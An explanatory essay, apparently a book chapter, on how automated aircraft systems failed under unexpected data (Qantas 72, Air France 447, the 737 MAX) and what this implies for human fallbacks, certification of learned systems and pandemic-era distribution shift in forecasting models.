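The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) spent three years investigating the accident, and the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the rule in detail. The three main flight computers all used it, checking the readings 25 times a second. Slightly simplified, it had four steps:

1. Compare all three readings with the middle one. If a unit's reading is too far from it for more than one second, ignore that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
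2. If units 1 and 2, which have vanes on opposite sides, are both close to the middle reading, use their average, and limit how fast the result can change.
3. If unit 1 or unit 2 is too far from the middle reading, keep using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. After 1.2 seconds, use the average of whatever units 1 and 2 are reporting at that moment, with no comparison and no limit on the change. Then go back to step 2.

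The reason for step 4 was that Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest an aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. After that, the computers had to take a fresh value before they could hold one again.

The timing also seemed to make the fresh value safe. If unit 1 went wrong and stayed wrong, the computers would reject it after one second, before the hold ended, and average units 2 and 3 instead. A single brief false reading from unit 1, or spike, would be over by the time the hold ended. The rule failed only if unit 1 recovered within a second and was wrong again at 1.2 seconds.

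### Two spikes

At 12:40:26 local time, while the aircraft was at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean, unit 1 began to mix false values with correct ones. Its processor was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit did not mark the false air data as invalid, so other systems treated it as valid.

The first dive began two minutes later, at 12:42:27. Airbus reconstructed it by simulating pairs of spikes until the elevator movements matched those on the flight recorder. The table shows the pattern that matched.

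| Time since first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| Less than 1 second | Normal again | 2.3° | 2.3°, still held. Unit 1 has recovered too soon to be rejected |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the average, accepted without a check |
| About 1.6 seconds | Normal again | 2.3° | 26°, beginning to fall |
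| About 3 seconds | Normal | 2.3° | Low enough for the nose-down command to end |

At this altitude the stall protection had no waiting period, so the computer commanded the nose down as soon as it calculated the false angle. It moved the elevators by 10 degrees, 4 from stall protection and 6 from a function that counteracts the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack.

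A larger spike would have done less harm. If unit 1 had reported more than about 58 degrees, the average would have exceeded 30 degrees, and the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection. The limit on how fast the value could change was meant to keep sudden false jumps out of the calculation, but step 4 had let one in, and the limit then slowed the return to the true value. The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, although the second spike ended only about 0.4 seconds after the hold did.

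The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The flight recorder recorded −0.80 g near the middle of the aircraft, compared with 1 g when an aircraft is standing on the ground. At −0.80 g, anything loose accelerates towards the ceiling at 0.8 times the rate at which it would normally fall. The figure at the back of the cabin was probably beyond −1.2 g.

Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. Twelve people were seriously injured and another 39 needed hospital treatment. Among people whose seat-belt use investigators could establish, 31 per cent of those wearing belts were injured, compared with 93 per cent of those seated without them.

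### What the pilots could do

The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell about 150 feet. The stick began to work again when the false value dropped below the limit. In all, the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds before the captain began to climb back to 37,000 feet.

The pilots had two minutes' warning that something was wrong. The autopilot had disconnected two seconds after the fault began, and the crew were receiving stall warnings, overspeed warnings and a stream of caution messages. Only switching off the air-data part of unit 1 would have prevented the dive, but they received no message to do this. The only fault message about unit 1 concerned its inertial part, which senses the aircraft's motion, and nothing suggested that the flight controls were in danger. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect most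 crews to find the right switch in that time.

So the crew were not humans in the loop in any useful sense. Before the dive, they had time to act but did not know what the computers were going to do. Once the dive had made the danger obvious, the command was over before they could have switched anything off.

Two other flights show how much the missing information mattered. On 12 September 2006, the same unit had developed the same fault on the same aircraft. That crew took 30 minutes to switch off the unit's air data, after noticing an intermittent fault light, and the aircraft never pitched down. Maintenance staff then realigned and tested the unit and found no further problem. On 27 December 2008, the fault appeared in another Qantas A330. By then Airbus had issued a procedure for it. The crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

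### The redesign that introduced the weakness

Airbus had foreseen this outcome but not the way it came about. Its safety assessment listed a nose-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew" as a possible result of a falsely high angle of attack, and classified the failure as hazardous, one level below catastrophic. The analysts concluded that a single faulty unit could not cause it. They found that it could happen only if two units sent false data at once, and calculated that the probability of this was below one in a billion per flight hour.

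The engineers had originally copied the angle-of-attack rule from the older A320, whose version had no 1.2-second hold. During flight testing in December 1991 of the A340, which shares the A330's control system, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus redesigned the rule to prevent this and added the hold. The ATSB found that the redesign had unintentionally introduced the weakness.

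Airbus tested the new rule in the situation that had prompted the change and repeated earlier tests to check that nothing else had broken. These tests were sensible, but like the protections described earlier, they covered problems that had already appeared, and nobody had a reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

The engineers knew about spikes. Airbus told the investigators that spikes could occur on many flights, but in its experience a given flight had very few, if any. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure mode.

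A rough calculation shows why this assumption mattered so much. Suppose that spikes last half a second and occur at random, and call two spikes a dangerous pair if the second is present 1.2 seconds after the first begins. Then

dangerous pairs per hour ≈ (spikes per hour)² × (length of a spike in hours)

A dangerous pair should occur about once in 72 million hours if there is one spike every 100 hours, but about once in two hours if there is one spike a minute. Making spikes 6,000 times as frequent therefore makes dangerous pairs 36 million times as frequent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a rule could similarly be almost perfectly safe with a healthy unit and unsafe within hours with a faulty one.

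The ATSB thought Airbus could probably have found the weakness by systematically trying different inputs in each of the rule's modes, particularly during transitions between them. This would not have been a large task for a change this small. An engineer could have simulated two half-second spikes, with the second starting just after the first ended, and then started the second 0.04 seconds later in each run. This would have exposed the problem within about ten runs. But that is easy to see in hindsight, and almost 20 years later the investigators couldn't establish how thoroughly Airbus had searched.

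### What 28 million flight hours prove

By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and Flight 72 was the only known case in which false data from one unit had made the computers pitch the aircraft down. The certification guidance allowed a hazardous failure at most once in 10 million hours, so the ATSB concluded that the aircraft's record met the standard.

A single event is weak evidence about a rate, though. If such events happen at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million, and the higher rate is twice the permitted maximum.

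Airbus had set itself a stricter target of less than one in a billion, which no realistic amount of flying could have confirmed. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing no events in T hours is

P(no events) = e^(−λT)

For λ = 10⁻⁹, this falls to 5 per cent only when T reaches about 3 billion hours. The fleet would have had to fly more than a hundred times as many hours as it did, without an accident of this kind, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than the target.

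A bigger problem with relying on the record is that nearly all of those hours tested the rule on good data. Software does not wear out, and the same sequence of readings produces the same response each time, so the record mainly shows how rarely the dangerous sequence occurred. The repeated-spike fault is known to have occurred on only three flights. On one of them the aircraft dived, and on another the pilots switched off the air data within half a minute. Once the fault had begun, the risk was far higher than one in 28 million.

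The long record is still good evidence that the aircraft was safe in the conditions it usually met. The ATSB also thought the weakness was very unlikely to have caused anything worse than Flight 72. Below 500 feet, stall protection waited two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected the unit sending a spike before it lasted that long. The other function was inactive at low speed or with the flaps or landing gear down.

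### The fix

Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued its procedure for switching off a faulty unit. It then rewrote its rule for processing angle-of-attack data. The new version still averages the readings from units 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold. It makes additional comparisons between the three units' readings, and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack reading keeps jumping. By November 2009, all of Qantas's A330s had interim software with the new rule. During 2011, the European regulator certified permanent versions for all but one of the A330 and A340 models.

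Airbus also tested its rules for other measurements against repeated spikes and other patterns of false data, and changed several of them. It added what it learned to its guidance for designers.

Nobody has established what triggered the fault in unit 1. The investigators considered software errors, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference unlikely causes. They didn't have enough evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit one of the unit's chips. The new rule deals with the false readings whatever causes them.

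### JetBlue Flight 1230

The JetBlue aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped and the plane lost about 100 feet of altitude. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, Florida. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The board released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

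On an A320, elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, control the elevators. Maintenance staff concluded that one of them, ELAC 2, had malfunctioned and replaced it, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer*. The autopilot remained engaged throughout. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, reports that the uncontrolled movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another, according to the notice.

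On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of a recent event had shown that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. The company didn't name the flight, but The Air Current identified it as JetBlue's. The proposed mechanism is a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle passes through a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Changing one digit can greatly change the stored number. In seven binary digits, 2 is 0000010, and changing the first digit makes it 1000010, or 66.

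SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from a solar research centre at the Royal Observatory of Belgium, reports that Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except radiation. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on Airbus having included the true cause among the scenarios it tested. The A330's safety assessment also relied on a list of possible causes, and that list omitted the one that mattered.

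The solar part of the explanation is particularly doubtful. The Sun was not producing a burst of high-energy protons on 30 October, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray more plausible. A powerful solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its usual level, but on 11 and 12 November, after the incident. If only solar storms could cause the fault, airlines could reduce the risk by watching space-weather forecasts, but cosmic rays reach aircraft every day.

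The ATSB left open whether a particle strike triggered the Flight 72 incident, so the two aircraft may or may not have had the same kind of trigger. SIDC contrasts the two incidents, but it misreports the ATSB as having thought a strike extremely unlikely on Flight 72.

The NTSB writes that Airbus's preliminary assessment found a concern with the design of the ELAC software, which the NTSB calls a possible contributing factor. Investigators examined the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, in France, and sent other components to their makers for testing. The NTSB describes the investigation as ongoing, gives no cause, and does not mention radiation. The loss of height and the injuries are well established, and a fault involving the ELACs is likely, but the particle's role is Airbus's inference.

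European and US regulators issued emergency directives on the day of Airbus's announcement, without waiting for certainty. Airlines had to modify their aircraft by 30 November or stop flying them, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. SIDC reports that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification by 1 December.

The repair was quick because it largely meant going back to older software. Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 with L103+, according to AeroInside. Reinstalling an earlier version can't stop particles from hitting a chip, so the older software presumably handles corrupted data better. If that is right, an update had introduced a weakness here too, as the 1991 redesign did on the A330. But neither Airbus's announcement nor the NTSB's text explains what the newer version did differently.

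### Redundancy and shared assumptions

Redundancy, the use of several components where one would do, works very well against independent faults. Suppose that each of three units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about

3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three units, the chance of a joint failure from that cause is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, over 30 times the chance that a majority fail independently. A fourth unit would make independent failures of a majority much rarer, but it would not prevent failures from the shared cause.

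On Flight 72, units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout, so the computers always had two correct readings and at most one false one. The error came from the rule that all three main computers used to combine the readings.

Airbus had also guarded against errors in the computers by giving each one two channels that checked each other's results, with software developed by different teams. This protects against a coding mistake, but both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the 1.2-second hold. Similarly, having different models did not protect hedge funds from one another in August 2007 if the models led them to hold the same shares.

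The two channels of computer 1 read the air data at slightly different moments, so their calculations disagreed during the first dive. The system detected this and transferred control of the elevators to computer 2, but that computer used the same rule and received the same false data from unit 1. At 12:45:08, computer 2 pitched the aircraft down again, to 3.5 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. According to Airbus's simulation, the captain's stick would have had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

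The backup provided some protection. After computer 2 also registered a fault, the system switched to the simpler mode without stall protection, which reduced the force of the second dive and would have reduced the force of any later ones. On JetBlue 1230, however, if the French notice is right, the nose dropped during a transfer between computers, a process that is supposed to keep an aircraft under control when one of them fails.

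A check that uses different information would protect better. An A330 flying level with its nose about 2 degrees up can't have an angle of attack of 26 degrees, and a computer could detect the contradiction by comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. The ATSB lists such a check among the features that would have prevented the accident or made it less severe. But it adds that designers have to weigh any added feature against the extra complexity and the risk of new design errors.

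## Automation that relied on pilots to recover: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Qantas Flight 72 could do nothing until the false command had ended. More often, engineers treat pilots as the fallback when a system cannot proceed normally. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, the automation switched itself off when speed readings disagreed, leaving the pilots to fly. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, an automatic function kept acting on one false reading, and Boeing had counted on the pilots to recognise this and stop it. The three crashes killed 574 people. All the rules involved were hand-written, and the computers seem to have followed them correctly.

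### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 like Flight 72, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were in the seats. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

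The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules that turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Alternate law has no stall protection. Removing the protection was sensible when the data were unreliable, as Flight 72 had shown, but it meant the pilots could now stall the aircraft by pulling back too hard on the stick.

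The final report of the BEA, the French accident investigators, gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
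| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying sets full thrust and pulls up again |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12:17 | 132 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down, and the stall warning restarts |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault lasted about a minute. By roughly 2:11:06 all three speed displays matched. But the aircraft was near the top of its climb and losing speed, and the pilot flying kept pulling up.

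The stall warning stopped because the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. The design assumed that an airliner moving that slowly would be on a runway, where a stall warning would be a nuisance. In this stall, air was meeting the aircraft from so far below that the Pitot probes gave speeds under the limit, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Silence normally means that the wing is flying properly, so this was a relation shift for the pilots, though nobody can know how much it misled them.

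The BEA attributed much of the Air France 447 crash to the crew, who made unsuitable control inputs, did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for that failure, and never diagnosed the stall. It also studied more than a dozen earlier cases in which A330s or their sister model, the A340, had lost their speed readings in cruise. The crew kept control in all of them, so pilots were able to take over from the automation in this situation and usually did.

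### Why MCAS kept pushing the nose down

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. It moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail that pilots adjust, or "trim", to hold the nose at a steady angle. The US accident investigators set out its rule in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Slightly simplified, it had four steps:

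1. If a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up, and the angle of attack is above a threshold, move the stabiliser nose-down.
2. When the angle of attack falls below the threshold, move the stabiliser back.
3. If the pilots use their trim switches, stop.
4. If the angle of attack is still too high five seconds after they finish, go back to step 1.

With a correct reading, lowering the nose would reduce the angle and the sequence would end at step 2. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the difference was 59 degrees. Lowering the nose could not correct a broken sensor's reading, so the computers never reached step 2, and each correction by the pilots restarted the five-second wait.

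On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but towards the end they did not fully reverse it. Each MCAS command could move the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots undid only 2 degrees of each full command, four commands would leave the stabiliser 2 degrees further nose-down.

Two cutout switches in the cockpit disconnected all electric trim. The Ethiopian crew apparently used them after the second MCAS command, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the pilots briefly used the electric trim again, which suggests they had reconnected the system. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

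### One sensor and four seconds

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. The first version of MCAS also needed a high g-force reading before it would act. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where an aircraft can approach a stall without high g-forces, and dropped the g-force requirement. It also raised the maximum stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing engineers had raised concerns about relying on a single sensor, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

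Boeing could use one sensor because it had rated a false MCAS activation as "major", two levels below catastrophic. Manufacturers rate each possible failure by its consequences, and a worse rating brings stricter requirements. Certification guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hundred times as often as a "hazardous" one, the next level up, and a single sensor can meet that limit.

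The rating depended partly on how fast pilots would react. CBS News reported that Boeing had assumed about four seconds, and federal guidelines contained the same figure, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. At low speed MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second. An unwanted activation would therefore move it 1.1 degrees if the pilot stopped it after four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten.

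The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing had evidence in 2012 against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In a flight simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". In an email that November, a Boeing employee wrote that "the reaction time was long" (Fortune, 2020). According to CBS News, the result appeared in six internal reports over several years, but Boeing never told its customers or the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

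A Boeing test pilot's slow response to an early version of MCAS in a simulator was a good reason to test more pilots. One response can't show how long pilots take on average, but Boeing needed nearly every crew to respond in time, and the test pilot should have had an easier task than airline pilots, most of whom didn't know that MCAS existed.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the safety of MCAS after making it stronger. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing failed to redo its safety assessments. The NTSB writes that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator and kept the same rating. Both could be true if Boeing repeated the pilots' evaluation without redoing the formal analysis.

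After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The agency's risk analysis, which the House committee made public in December 2019, estimated that without a software change there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on that change, and the Ethiopian crash happened within five months of the Lion Air crash.

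### Several alarms at once

Boeing's simulator tests of a false activation left out the false angle-of-attack reading. Engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. These were all signs of a stabiliser moving by itself, and the pilots had a procedure for that.

On the accident flights, the same false angle also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The computers use the angle of attack to correct their airspeed and altitude readings, so those readings were also wrong on one side, and alerts warned that the two sides disagreed on both. The stick shaker indicated that the nose was too high while MCAS was pushing it too low. Each alert gave the pilots a reason to consider a different checklist.

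Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots under one set of conditions and relied on it under another. Testing more pilots in the same way would not have exposed this distribution shift in the evidence about pilots.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, but that crew landed safely. They worked through three checklists. The captain turned the cutout switches off, then on again, and when the problem returned, he left them off for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped with the diagnosis, according to press reports. The certification assumption covered all crews, so it would have been wrong even if, as some people in aviation concluded from this flight, better pilots would have saved the two flights that crashed. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

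The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, considering all the alarms that a failure could trigger, and change the aircraft's design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to have makers of other airliners do the same and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods to test assumptions about pilots, then require manufacturers to use them. It also recommended that the FAA set standards for systems that show pilots which action matters most, then require such systems. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

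Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and never so strongly that pilots can't overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge had explained decades earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), why fallbacks of this kind are weak. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. But the operator still has to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to be the hardest part of the job.

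Operators also lose the practice they need to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may handle it like a beginner. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Knowledge also fades without use, and Bainbridge feared that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

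A person taking over control also needs time to understand the situation. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When the captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit, the aircraft had already stalled and was 166 seconds from hitting the ocean.

Long-haul flying gives pilots little practice at flying by hand. In the previous six months, the co-pilot who was monitoring had flown 204 hours, with 11 take-offs and 9 landings. If pilots fly by hand for about five minutes at each, this co-pilot would have done so for about 100 minutes, or less than 1 per cent of the time, and almost none of it at high altitude. The BEA found that neither of the captain's co-pilots had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual handling at high altitude.

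Bainbridge recommended regular practice, realistic simulators and automation whose failures are easy to see. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought the plant should not be built if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Bainbridge also predicted that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would have the least experience of handling failures.

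### Experiments on pilots

Bainbridge cited studies but ran no experiment. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested the argument about skills with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use and asked them during the flight what they were thinking about. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were a little rusty but mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. So Bainbridge seems to have been more right about knowledge than about physical skill.

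In 2013 Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, including a stall, first in the familiar way and then unexpectedly. The pilots responded well and similarly when they knew what was coming, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when they didn't. Boeing's four-second assumption was closer to the condition in which pilots knew what was coming. Both samples were small. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong eventually, so the effects of real surprise may be worse.

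Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's work in the 1940s to claim that nobody can watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter after that. Their performance declined, but they still caught most of the double jumps, so Bainbridge's claim was too strong.

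### What falling accident rates can show

Flying became far safer while cockpits became more automated, which is the obvious reply to Bainbridge. Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations. The third introduced digital displays and computers that manage the route, and the fourth added fly-by-wire controls that prevent stalls and other dangerous manoeuvres. By Airbus's figures, the fourth generation has had roughly half as many fatal accidents per flight as the third, and both have had far fewer than the first. The rate of accidents in which the crew lost control of the aircraft, which these protections are meant to prevent, was about three-quarters lower in the fourth generation than in the third.

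Accident reports also give a biased view of automation, because a prevented accident produces no report. When US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after hitting geese, its stall protection was active in the last seconds. People know this only because the flight was famous. A prevented stall usually leaves at most an entry in an airline's private data.

The bias can be large. Suppose that pilots without automation would have ten crashes in ten million flights, and that automation prevents eight of these but causes a new one. Investigators would blame automation for one of the three remaining crashes, even though it cut the total by 70 per cent.

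The comparison between generations can't show how much of the improvement came from automation. Newer aircraft also have better engines, and older ones often end up with poorer airlines that fly to worse-equipped airports. Comparing accident rates within the same year removes the effect of general improvements in training and air traffic control, but not this difference between airlines. The fall in loss-of-control accidents is better evidence, since the protections are designed to prevent them. Airbus has an interest in the result because it pioneered fly-by-wire airliners. It also counts the 737 MAX in the third generation.

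Even if automation deserves all the credit, Bainbridge could still be right. The rate of accidents in which pilots fail to recover from a handover is

accidents per flight = handovers per flight × chance that the pilots fail after a handover

Suppose that better automation cuts handovers to the pilots from one in 1,000 flights to one in 100,000, while lack of practice raises the chance that pilots fail to recover from 1 in 10,000 handovers to 1 in 1,000. Accidents following a handover then fall from one in 10 million flights to one in 100 million, although each handover is ten times as dangerous. The accident record therefore supports automating airliners, but it gives little reason to assume that pilots will recover from any particular failure. Manufacturers need to measure the pilots' failure rate during handovers separately, as the NTSB recommended.

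### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed flying long cruise segments with one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently show that it is.

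Under the proposal, the second pilot would be away for two hours or more, whereas current European guidance allows cockpit naps of up to 45 minutes. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, about eight times as long as Air France 447 took to reach the sea. In simulator tests, crews found it hard to work together again after an interrupted rest, and most pilots struggled to follow a rule that the woken pilot should wait before helping. The tests found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance, but few pilots took part.

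A sleeping pilot also can't monitor the one who is awake. In one simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that detected incapacitation as well as a colleague does.

The study did not show that the proposal is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the new cockpit systems, so they could not assess how well those systems would compensate for a missing pilot. EASA wants more research and new technology before proceeding, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, maintains that automation can't make up for the missing pilot. Its members' jobs are at stake, but Rutten and colleagues also found no adequate substitute for two pilots checking each other's work.

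The manufacturers' proposal would require an autopilot to remain available after a system failure. This would rule out a handover like Air France 447's, in which one fault disabled both the autopilot and the stall protection.

### Learned systems in the cockpit

Regulators are now deciding how to approve learned systems for aircraft. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 companies were demonstrating cockpit AI systems at EASA's conference in Cologne, and the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

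The approach starts from an operational domain, a declared set of conditions in which the system should work. EASA (2026), a paper for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific regulators, lists questions to ask an applicant, including whether the training data represented that domain, whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones, and how anyone will detect that the data have drifted once the system is in service. The paper also warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and asks whether the role expected of that person is realistic when things go wrong. Nobody pressed Boeing firmly enough on whether pilots could realistically respond within four seconds, as it had assumed.

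A learned system's operating domain is hard to define because measurements that are normal separately can be abnormal together. A speed of 60 knots is normal on a runway, and an altitude of 35,000 feet is normal in cruise. A list of permitted ranges for each measurement would allow both, but a learned system that received them together, as Air France 447's computers did, would be far outside its training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for defining these domains because EASA had given developers no further guidance.

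A second safeguard is a monitor that checks each input during flight and rejects those too unlike the training data. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* examined such monitoring for a neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images. A monitor could catch the odd combination of speed and altitude, but then something else has to do the system's job. Pilots can carry on without a system that only advises them, but if the system flies the aircraft, rejecting its input at the wrong moment would leave them with an unfamiliar problem and no time to study it.

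The draft guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June also covers operations in which the responsible person is somewhere else or not present. Aircraft in these operations need an automatic fallback, which would not help if it relied on the same blocked probes.

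## Forecasting, fraud, hospital and house-pricing systems in the pandemic

By early 2020, power companies, shops, banks and hospitals already relied on machine-learning systems. In March, governments across Europe and North America closed schools, shops and offices to slow the spread of Covid-19. Within days, people worked, shopped and used hospitals differently, and many models fitted to data from earlier years faced a large distribution shift at the same time.

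The pandemic was a natural experiment because it let researchers compare conditions before and after a change they did not arrange. But so much changed at once that they often can't tell why a system did worse. If a hospital model did worse in April 2020, the cause might have been different patients, a new disease or changes in how staff recorded things.

Much of what people remember about retail and fraud systems in spring 2020 is anecdote. MIT Technology Review reported that May that toilet paper, face masks and hand sanitiser had taken over Amazon's top searches within days. It also reported that bulk orders had disrupted the automated stock system of a company supplying sauces to Indian shops, and that a fraud-detection firm had intervened because so many people were suddenly buying garden equipment and power tools. These stories are plausible, but several came from firms that sold or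 repaired such systems, and without error rates nobody can tell how badly the systems performed.

### Electricity demand in France

Power companies have to match production to demand because they can store little electricity. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) measured how the lockdown affected the kind of model that the researchers' employer, the electricity company EDF, mainly used for forecasting. The model adds up separate effects, such as the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand a day and a week earlier. The researchers fitted it to data from January 2012 to August 2019, then tested it and several adjusted versions on later periods.

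| Method | Average error, Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Treat every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Apply a correction learned from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Rescale each effect as new data arrive | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted mix of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

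This was mainly a relation shift. A mild Tuesday in March had the same weather and calendar inputs as one a year earlier, but demand was lower because offices and factories were closed. Using the previous day's demand as an input helped less than one might expect. The model had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, including the usual rise from Sunday to Monday, but under lockdown demand differed much less between days.

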